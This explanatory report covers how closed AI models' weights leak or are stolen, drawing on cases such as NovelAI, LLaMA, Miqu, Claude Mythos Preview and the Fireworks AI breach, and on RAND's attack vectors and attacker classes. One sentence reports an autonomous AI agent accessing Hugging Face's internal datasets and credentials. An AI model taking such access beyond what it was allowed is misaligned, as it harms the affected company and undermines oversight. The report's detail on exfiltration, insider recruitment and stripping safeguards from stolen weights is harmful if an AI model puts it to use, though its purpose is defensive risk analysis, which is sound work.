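# How closed AI models leak, and how the risk can be modelled

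## What keeps a model closed, and what counts as a leak

A closed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use but cannot copy. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. A user sends a request, and the company's computers work out an answer and send back only that. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one that anyone can download and run. The difference is who has the model's files, which someone could steal, mislay or pass on. Security researchers, forecasters and lawmakers have therefore tried to work out how likely a closed model is to leak, and how. Their answers are hard to compare, partly because they do not all define a leak the same way.

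### The weights and the servers that hold them

The files contain the model's weights. A large language model is a long calculation that uses the text so far to guess what comes next, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the guesses. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer uses the same set for every customer.

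The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the precision with which the developer stores them. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 405 gigabytes at 8 bits, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). The same paper lists another open-weight model, DeepSeek v3, at about 1.3 terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, assumes that the leading closed models also run to terabytes. Any of these would fit on one or two shop-bought hard drives.

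A model worth billions of dollars can fit on a disk because its weights record only the outcome of training, not the work that went into it. RAND cites thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU is the kind of chip on which these models run) for OpenAI's GPT-4, at a reported cost of $78 million, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a copy of the weights does not have to repeat this work. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, adds that for many providers the trained model is the whole product, and that a competitor with a copy could sell the same service at almost no extra cost.

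Inference means running a finished model, and an inference server is a computer that does this with the model's weights loaded into the memory of its GPUs. Customers reach the server through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which their own software sends requests and receives replies. A chat website works the same way but is easier to use. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it a little further on the customer's own examples, but the developer keeps the adjusted weights too. Bengio and colleagues classify models offered in any of these ways as closed, along with models that no outsider can use.

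A developer with paying customers has to keep its service online at all hours, which limits how far it can isolate the machines that hold the weights. Training tends to happen on uniform, purpose-built clusters, whereas *CloakLM* describes inference as spread over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, all holding a file that stays unchanged for a long time. Even so, RAND judged weights easier to protect than a developer's other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can remember. Very few staff need to read the whole weights file, so the developer can put a restricted interface between them and the weights, and the file's size makes copying easier to notice.

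### What a copy of the weights allows

As long as the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can limit what people do with it. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and can also filter inputs and outputs with separate programs, keep logs, ban accounts, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

These safeguards do not stop someone who has the weights. Refusals come from training, so further training can undo them, and Bengio and colleagues cite many studies in which researchers did this with open-weight models. Filters are even easier to avoid, because someone running a copy elsewhere can leave them out. The developer has no logs from that copy and no account to ban. It also cannot repair the copy, though it can fix a flaw in the model it hosts for every user at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also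 warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the altered model at scale.

The difference between closed and open models is large but not absolute. People still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many who download an open model lack the skill or the wish to alter it. But a determined user who has the weights can keep trying with nobody watching.

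A thief who has the weights needs only two other things to run the model, according to RAND. The first is the model's architecture, the plan of the calculation that fixes where each number goes, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The second is computing power for inference, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Buying the hardware outright costs more. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B in its 8-bit form takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers, and that the hardware for its 16-bit form costs around $300,000. That would stop most hobbyists from buying their own machines, but not a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state, and anyone can rent the chips by the hour.

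### Four events that go by the same name

News reports use "leak" for at least four different things, which leave the developer in very different positions.

| Event | What the outsider has | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use through the service | Answers from the model | Close the access and carry on |
| Loss of code or documents | Knowledge of how a product or model works | Change the product; the knowledge stays out |
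| Loss of the weights to one party | A working copy | Pursue the thief and try to stop the copy spreading |
| Open circulation of the weights | A working copy, as does anyone else who wants one | Ask websites to take copies down |

The Mythos affair of April 2026 belongs in the first row. Anthropic had announced that it would give a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another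 company. Although the headline uses the word "leaked", the article describes only use of the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached beyond one vendor's systems. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had got in, China had too. That is a guess, and even if it is right, it concerns access, which Anthropic can cut off.

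Unauthorised use is also an ordinary criminal trade, in which thieves resell access to other people's AI accounts without taking the model's weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites research by Google's security teams that puts the fraudulent charges to victims at up to $100,000 in a day.

A month before the Mythos affair, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, that mistakenly included the full source code. The code had around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Competitors could learn from the source code how Anthropic directs its model to use other software, but they could not run Claude with it because the release did not contain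 the weights.

Losses of this second kind can still be serious. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns such methods saves a great deal, though it must still gather data and pay for its own training run. Methods are also harder to contain than weights, because they are kept in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in conversation.

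Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked. The two statements are compatible because RAND's clear case, Meta's LLaMA, leaked without a break-in at Meta. It spread online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers.

The closest case to a confirmed theft since then is that of Fireworks AI, which runs AI systems for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and in its first notice it reported no sign of access to customers' models. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, intruders got in again on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines.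 In November the company said that the intruders had reached some customers' datasets and, in 林's account, incomplete model weights. Incomplete weights may be worth very little, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume in their model of such thefts that a partial copy has far less value than a full one. The Fireworks case therefore shows that intruders can reach weights on a commercial host, but not that anyone has stolen a complete frontier model.

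A government or rival company that stole a complete model might keep the copy to itself, and everyone else would go on using the model through the API. A closed model becomes fully open only when copies circulate openly. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the copies they find, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can post it again. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can produce part of the same result without the weights leaking. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms were distilling models on a large scale.

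### What a model of leak risk must specify

A probability of "a leak" is meaningless unless we know which asset, attackers and period it covers, and whether the event is the theft itself, its discovery or the publication of the weights. Forecasting sites show how much depends on these definitions, because they have to write down the terms on which a bet pays out.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* stood at 41% in May 2026. It resolves YES only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses, before 2027, a cyberattack in which it believes an attacker took the weights of a proprietary model. An employee walking out with a disk would probably not count, nor would a theft that the company kept quiet about or discovered in 2028. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* contains a much wider question, on whether the weights of any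 frontier lab's system will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. The narrowest question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), covered only the publication of one named model's weights within a period of less than eight months. Its 57 forecasters settled on 1%, and the weights did not become public.

A forecasting question about leaks needs to define the stolen asset as carefully as the outcome. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, another forecasting question, also covers checkpoints, which are copies of a model that a developer saves partway through training. A stolen checkpoint counts if training was at least 70% complete or the checkpoint already had frontier capabilities. Theft by insiders also counts if they acted for Russian interests and not purely for their own gain.

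Any risk model should treat discovery and disclosure separately, because unreported thefts can't be counted. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery. But unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, meets that definition only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

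Brown and colleagues define the theft they model more explicitly than most. The asset is the weights on an inference server. The attacker is a skilled hacking group that has already broken in and can read the weights, but has nobody on site to carry out a drive, so it must send the data out over the network. The attacker succeeds if it gets the full file out before the defender notices. The model gives the probability of success once a break-in has happened. The chance of a theft this year is that probability multiplied by the chance of such a break-in this year, which the model leaves out.

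Units cause similar confusion. A probability per attempt is the share of attacks that succeed. A probability per year also depends on the number of attempts. If five independent attempts come in a year and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Brown and colleagues model detection this way, giving the defender a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1%, a thief who needs 30 days succeeds 74% of the time, and one who needs 300 days succeeds only 5% of the time. They hold *p* constant for simplicity, but in practice it might rise as the thief moves more data, or jump when the defender installs a new tool.

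To compare these choices, suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing the weights of its best model. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that the developer finds out and says so within the year, and a 20% chance that the weights are in open circulation by the end of the year.

| What the model estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| Open circulation, one developer, one year | 2% |
| Theft that the developer announces, one developer, one year | 4% |
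| Theft, one developer, one year | 10% |
| Theft from at least one of four such developers, one year | 34% |
| Theft, one developer, five years | 41% |
| Theft from at least one of four such developers, five years | 88% |

Every row describes the same scenario, and an author could call any of them "the risk of a leak". The two rows with four developers also assume that thefts are independent, which is probably wrong, because the same attackers target all the leading companies and a flaw in widely used software would expose several at once. If thefts cluster, the chance that at least one developer suffers a theft in a year is lower than 34%, and the chance that several do is higher than it would be if thefts were independent.

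## Known leaks and near misses

The percentages in that example are illustrative, and there are few real cases. At least three times since 2022, the complete weights of a model that its developer meant to restrict have become publicly available. In other cases, intruders broke into a developer's or supplier's systems but took less than a whole model.

### Three models that got out whole

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures with AI. Its owner, a small American company called Anlatan, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022, using a version of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion that it had trained further on anime-style illustrations. Three days later an intruder broke into Anlatan's code repositories and took source code and the weights of the image model. The files soon appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which users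 download from one another rather than from a central server.

Anlatan confirmed the break-in within days. By then hobbyists were already running the model at home, which was easy because its weights took up only a few gigabytes. They later blended those weights into their own models. Anlatan had to pursue the copies one at a time. In a takedown notice to GitHub, it said it had caught the same user distributing its model and development code twice.

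Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, leaked without a break-in. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights, under a non-commercial licence, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted all four sizes, about 220 gigabytes in total, as a torrent on 4chan. The leak was public from the start, so Meta did not need to detect it. One user proposed adding the torrent link to the download instructions on Meta's GitHub page.

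Meta had hosting sites take down some copies but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks before sharing the model. A month later Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to its models, so it could hand out copies in a way that OpenAI or Anthropic could not. The LLaMA leak is therefore poor evidence of how carefully those companies guard their weights, but it does show that a shared model can leak in a week.

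Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored at lower precision, which made the file smaller but somewhat reduced the model's quality. Mistral left the files up, and Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit the company.

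Mensch added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own model. If every customer's copy has a different pattern, the developer can trace a leaked file to the customer it came from. That might deter an employee who could be fired, but it can't bring the file back. The watermark may also not last, because keeping one intact after someone has modified the model is still an open problem, according to Bengio and colleagues.

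LLaMA and Miqu leaked from copies that their developers had given to outsiders. NovelAI's model leaked from the systems of its developer, Anlatan. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that no theft of weights had been confirmed by December 2025, but they probably meant thefts from leading developers, and Anlatan was not one. No leading developer is known to have announced such a theft in 2026 either.

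### Intrusions that stopped short of a whole model

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024. The newspaper did not report how the intruder got in, or that any of the material had turned up elsewhere.

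OpenAI had known about the intrusion for more than a year. Its executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot check that belief. The reason for not telling the public is also worrying, because it would apply equally to a theft of weights, which are not customer information.

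Many of the weights on Fireworks AI's servers are customers' own fine-tuned versions of a model. Others are open-weight models, which Notion, a maker of workplace software, ran on Fireworks, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Fireworks' notices, describes two intrusions. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026, someone used the company's internal credentials to read the passwords and keys that a small number of customers had stored with their evaluation jobs so that one program could access another. The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked Fireworks' cloud provider. A day later, an intruder ran an unauthorised job on Fireworks' development machines. According to the report, Fireworks detected this the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25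 October.

Fireworks took much longer to work out what it had lost. Its first public notice, on 9 October, confirmed only that someone had reached the secrets. On 9 November it added billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). That article ties these losses to the early October intrusion, whereas 杨 lists them for the two intrusions together. On 2 November Fireworks told its customer Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which Notion found to be synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set, which included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

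"Incomplete models" could mean part of a finished file, which nobody can run properly without the rest, or a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which may work almost as well as the final model. 林 describes the weights as incomplete and 杨 describes them as unfinished, presumably both translating the same English phrase. 杨 reports that Fireworks responded by moving some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection for storage and networks, which slightly supports the checkpoint interpretation. The company's quoted statements don't make clear whether the intruders copied the weights or could only read them, and none of these accounts mentions a copy turning up elsewhere.

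The intruders may have wanted keys rather than models, since Fireworks linked the attack to the trade in stolen access to AI services, which depends on keys. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what some of those keys opened. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension in the cache of Cursor's online marketplace. A developer could lose model weights in the same way if it gave a supplier a key to a store that held them.

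The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also got access through a supplier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they used the login of the forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the stolen data that helped them find Mythos came from Mercor, a recruitment and training company for the AI industry. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story. An unnamed source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but SiliconANGLE reports no separate evidence for that.

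None of the news reports mentions weights, and a contractor doesn't need them to test a model through a hosted service. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests it had not detected the group on its own. The group had been using the model for about two weeks when Bloomberg published the story, and had reportedly skipped hacking tasks to avoid attention.

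David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that something like this was bound to happen. Anthropic had opened the model to about 40 companies, and Lindner thought that thousands of people in them probably had access. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1% with ten people, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up. With a lower figure, it would take more people to reach the same risk, but a developer that kept adding people would eventually reach it.

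The same arithmetic applied to LLaMA, but the outcome was much worse because Meta had given its researchers the model file and could not get it back after a single leak. Anthropic had given its partners a login, which it could cancel. When a developer wants outsiders to test a model before release, whether it gives them a file or a login probably matters more than how carefully it chooses them.

Developers sometimes expose their own systems by mistake, without any attack. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left an API key in a code repository on GitHub. The key gave access to private models that appeared to have been made for working with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. An outside security consultant first publicised the leak. Anthropic exposed the Claude Code source in March 2026 through a packaging error, according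 to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Neither mistake is known to have exposed weights.

Hosting sites are also exposed. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent, which turned out to be running on OpenAI's models, accessed some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI (2026).

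### Where the copies came from, and who noticed

| Case | Where the leaker or intruder got in | Complete weights? | How the public found out | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | The developer's own repositories | Yes | The files appeared online | Days |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | The developer's messaging system | No | Journalists | More than a year |
| LLaMA, 2023 | A copy shared with researchers | Yes | The files appeared online | A week at most |
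| Miqu, 2024 | A copy held by a customer | Yes | The files appeared online | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's login | No | Journalists | About two weeks |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | A company that hosts customers' models | Incomplete | The company's notices | 3 days for the first intrusion, 34 for the weights |

Four of these six cases, including two of the three in which complete weights leaked, involved outsiders with legitimate access or companies working for the developer or its customers. The third complete leak was of NovelAI's model, but its developer, Anlatan, was a small company with a small model file, and a thief who could empty its repositories could not necessarily do the same at Google. On this evidence, handing out copies has been riskier than keeping them on the developer's own machines.

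A developer's weights can still leak after it stops handing out copies. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies' data centres and cloud services, so the security of their weights depends partly on those companies. A large cloud provider is presumably much better defended than a researcher's laptop or a customer's office, but the second Fireworks intrusion began at a cloud provider, and Fireworks' own defences did not stop the intruder from moving on to its machines.

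The list is also seriously biased. All three leaks of complete weights became known because someone posted the files. Anyone who wants everyone to have a model has to publish it, which reveals the leak, while a government or rival company that wants the model for its own use has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The list therefore probably includes most of the leaks in which weights were published, at least for well-known models, but few or none of the thefts in which they were kept private. This makes it poor evidence that hobbyists and careless customers are the main threat.

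A quiet theft can get onto the list only if the developer notices it, realises that the thief took weights, and tells someone who makes it public. Any of these steps can fail. Uber's alerts did not go off, and a group of strangers used Mythos Preview for two weeks before the public heard about the intrusion. Fireworks noticed its first intruder but initially found no sign that anyone had reached customers' models. OpenAI knew about the intrusion into its forum and chose not to announce it. These cases involved less valuable assets than weights, and a developer may watch its weights more closely than its chat messages. But as far as anyone has said, the attackers were criminals and private individuals, and a state's intelligence service should be harder to spot.

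Suppose a quiet theft of weights has a one-in-ten chance of ever becoming public. Five such thefts would then all stay secret 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading developer would therefore be unsurprising even if several had succeeded, which makes it hard to estimate a yearly rate from these cases.

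## The routes to the weights and the attackers who can use them

Few thefts of weights have come to light, so people who model the risk rely mostly on expert judgement. Most start from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a developer's weights, and estimates how likely attackers of different strengths are to succeed with each.

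### How RAND drew up its list

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen were current or former employees of leading AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The rest were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry, and two experts on insiders (people who misuse their legitimate access). The group knew AI companies well, but probably only a minority had seen a state's spying operations from the inside.

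RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real attack that had used it. It also listed a vector if several experts said that such attacks had happened in secret, or if most of those who commented thought the vector was new but likely. Almost all the real attacks hit other targets, such as banks, retailers and government departments, so they show that a vector works but not that anyone has used it to steal an AI model.

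The vectors fall into nine categories.

| Category and number of vectors | What the attacker does | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Uses a software flaw to take control of a machine | Attackers used four flaws unknown to the maker to spy on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Steals or guesses a password or key, or tricks someone into giving it up | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung |
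| Undermining access control (4) | Breaks or forges the mechanism that decides who gets in | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the cipher machines it sold |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finds a copy or an entrance that the security team has overlooked | Attackers found backups of Uber's user data outside its live systems |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Exploits flaws in AI software, or copies a model by questioning it | Attackers used flaws in Ray, a framework common at AI companies, to reach models and sensitive data |
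| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaches isolated machines, taps lines or picks up signals that machines give off | The CIA eavesdropped on an Egyptian cipher machine from the office below the embassy |
| Physical access (7) | Gets to the machines in person, by deception or force | Intruders posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank in London |
| Supply chain (3) | Attacks a company whose products or services the target uses | Hackers hid a way in inside software updates from SolarWinds |
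| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes, persuades, threatens or plants an employee | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

Most thefts would combine several vectors. The intruders who robbed LastPass, a password storage company, first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The employee had not installed an update, released more than two years earlier, that fixed the flaw. The intruders then installed a program that recorded what the employee typed, and used the password they captured to get into LastPass's sensitive files. A thief who wanted weights would similarly have to enter the developer's network, find the machines that hold the weights, gain access to read them and send them out.

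The categories also offer separate routes to the weights, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose them to a bribed employee. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, called security "roughly a weakest link kind of game" in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo was reluctant to name the most important vector because it is whichever one a company has neglected.

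### Forgotten copies and trusted suppliers

A developer may guard its main copy of the weights well and overlook the others. Training leaves checkpoints behind, staff keep backups, and a researcher may copy a model for a quick experiment and never delete it. RAND points out that the security team may not know these copies exist.

Organisations have lost other kinds of data this way. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public because an access token opened more files than intended. The data included backups of employees' computers that contained passwords and keys. It was about 29 times the size of DeepSeek v3, so a file as large as a leading model can be exposed without anyone attacking the company.

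The leaked copies of LLaMA and Miqu were also secondary. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Mistral had been "pretty lax" with its model, and that neither leak was the kind of theft the report was about. That distinction is fair if the main worry is theft by a foreign intelligence service, but less so if the worry is that a model becomes public.

The Mythos group and the second Fireworks intruders both got in through suppliers. The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, shows how much further one such breach can reach. SolarWinds sold software to large organisations, whose computers accepted the updates it sent. According to Rodriguez and Harris, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service used those updates to install a hidden entrance at 18,000 organisations. They then focused on more than 200 of these, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Pentagon, and went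 undetected for about 14 months. The hackers directed each of those 200 or so intrusions by hand, so they were willing to put a lot of skilled labour into the targets they cared about.

Attackers can get in through a supplier even if what it sells doesn't look sensitive. The thieves who took financial data on 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, got in through the company that looked after its heating and air conditioning. Attackers can also get in through a supplier's own suppliers. According to RAND, Lapsus$ reached 366 companies in 2022 through Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, after getting into Okta through one of its contractors.

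AI developers also rely on a lot of code that other people wrote. In December 2022 someone added a malicious component to a pre-release version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, and the component sent sensitive data out of the machines that installed it. Nevo described the software and hardware used for machine learning as "shockingly insecure", even compared with ordinary software, and blamed the industry's hurry. The documentation for some widely used tools warns that they are not meant for secure environments.

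### Insiders

The experts disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Five of RAND's vectors work through people. An attacker can pay or persuade an employee to help, threaten one into helping, or train someone to apply for a job at the company. The attacker can also pressure the company itself, for example as an investor, or get its leaders to agree to share access. Insiders matter in the other categories too, because an employee may know where the spare copies are or already have the password that an outsider would have to steal. Careless employees also do harm, but RAND counts their mistakes under other headings, such as exposed passwords.

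Companies tend to misjudge how attackers recruit employees, according to Nevo. A recruiter can pretend to be anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs, but employers picture a stranger offering millions of dollars to betray those beliefs, and they trust their staff to refuse. An employee who thinks AI should belong to everybody might hear from a supposed campaigner for open models, while one who thinks the company is hiding dangers might hear from a supposed journalist. For someone who wants AI progress to slow down, a recruiter can invent a scheme that seems to serve that aim. AI companies employ many people with strong views on these questions, which probably makes this approach easier there than in most industries.

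A recruiter can also draw an employee in gradually. Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris how the recruiter may begin by asking for small favours that break a rule but seem harmless. Once the employee has done a few, the recruiter can threaten to report the employee. Some states use much cruder threats. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families.

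Nearly all the known cases come from governments and armed forces. Ana Montes had openly criticised US policy in Central America before Cuban intelligence approached her, and she passed on secrets from 1985 to 2001. In 2023 the US arrested two Navy sailors for selling military information to China. The closest corporate example on RAND's list is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. Nobody has published a similar case involving the weights of a leading model. Nevo said that victims and spies both prefer to keep such cases quiet, and that researchers outside government study them much less than hacking, so nobody can say how common they are.

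As with Mythos Preview, the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure that each would never leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten employees, it falls to 18%.

Nevo's 98% reliability figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and has no stated time period. It also looks too pessimistic. If four leading developers each had 50 such employees, the same arithmetic would give a 98% chance that at least one company had suffered a leak. None is known to have lost a model this way. Either employees are more reliable than that, or fewer of them can copy the full weights, or some thefts have stayed secret.

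RAND's experts disagreed about how far developers should cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can be secure only if at most a few dozen people have access. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. A developer can avoid part of this dispute by using a restricted interface to its weights.

### Five classes of attacker

To say who could use each vector, RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5.

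| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No hacking infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access |
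| OC3: insiders | An employee, with less expertise than a syndicate | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, including specialists in espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

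The classes describe operations rather than attackers. A skilled hacking group that tries the same trick on thousands of websites is running an OC1 or OC2 operation, even if it is capable of more advanced ones. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. The class a developer faces therefore depends partly on how badly someone wants its model, and demand could change quickly if the model turned out to be important for national security.

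The budgets are round numbers, but the OC4 figure seems reasonable. A state that ran 100 OC4 operations a year at full budget would spend $1 billion. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so a large state could afford this.

### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Four of the 38 rows show how much the vectors differ.

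| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff, for example with fake emails) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radiation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Almost anyone can trick an employee, so the row for that route starts high. Spare copies are much easier for a state to exploit than for a criminal group, presumably because a state has the time and reach to search for them. Side channels remain difficult even for OC5 attackers. They also carry too little data to send out a whole model, so an attacker would more likely use one to steal the key that unlocks the weights.

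Across the whole table, the number of vectors with a score of 4 or 5 is zero for OC1, two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The largest relative increase in this count is from OC2, a lone professional, to OC3, which is still below the levels that include states.

A score of 4 means that a single operation has a 60–80% chance of success against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five levels of defence. If the vector is a way of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Estimating the chance of theft from these scores therefore requires further assumptions about how the steps combine.

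Each score also combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to try. This explains some odd results. For example, seizing a data centre by military force scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, although RAND says a state would not find it very difficult. The low scores presumably reflect the enormous cost and the likely retaliation. A state desperate enough to accept both could have a far higher chance of success than the table implies.

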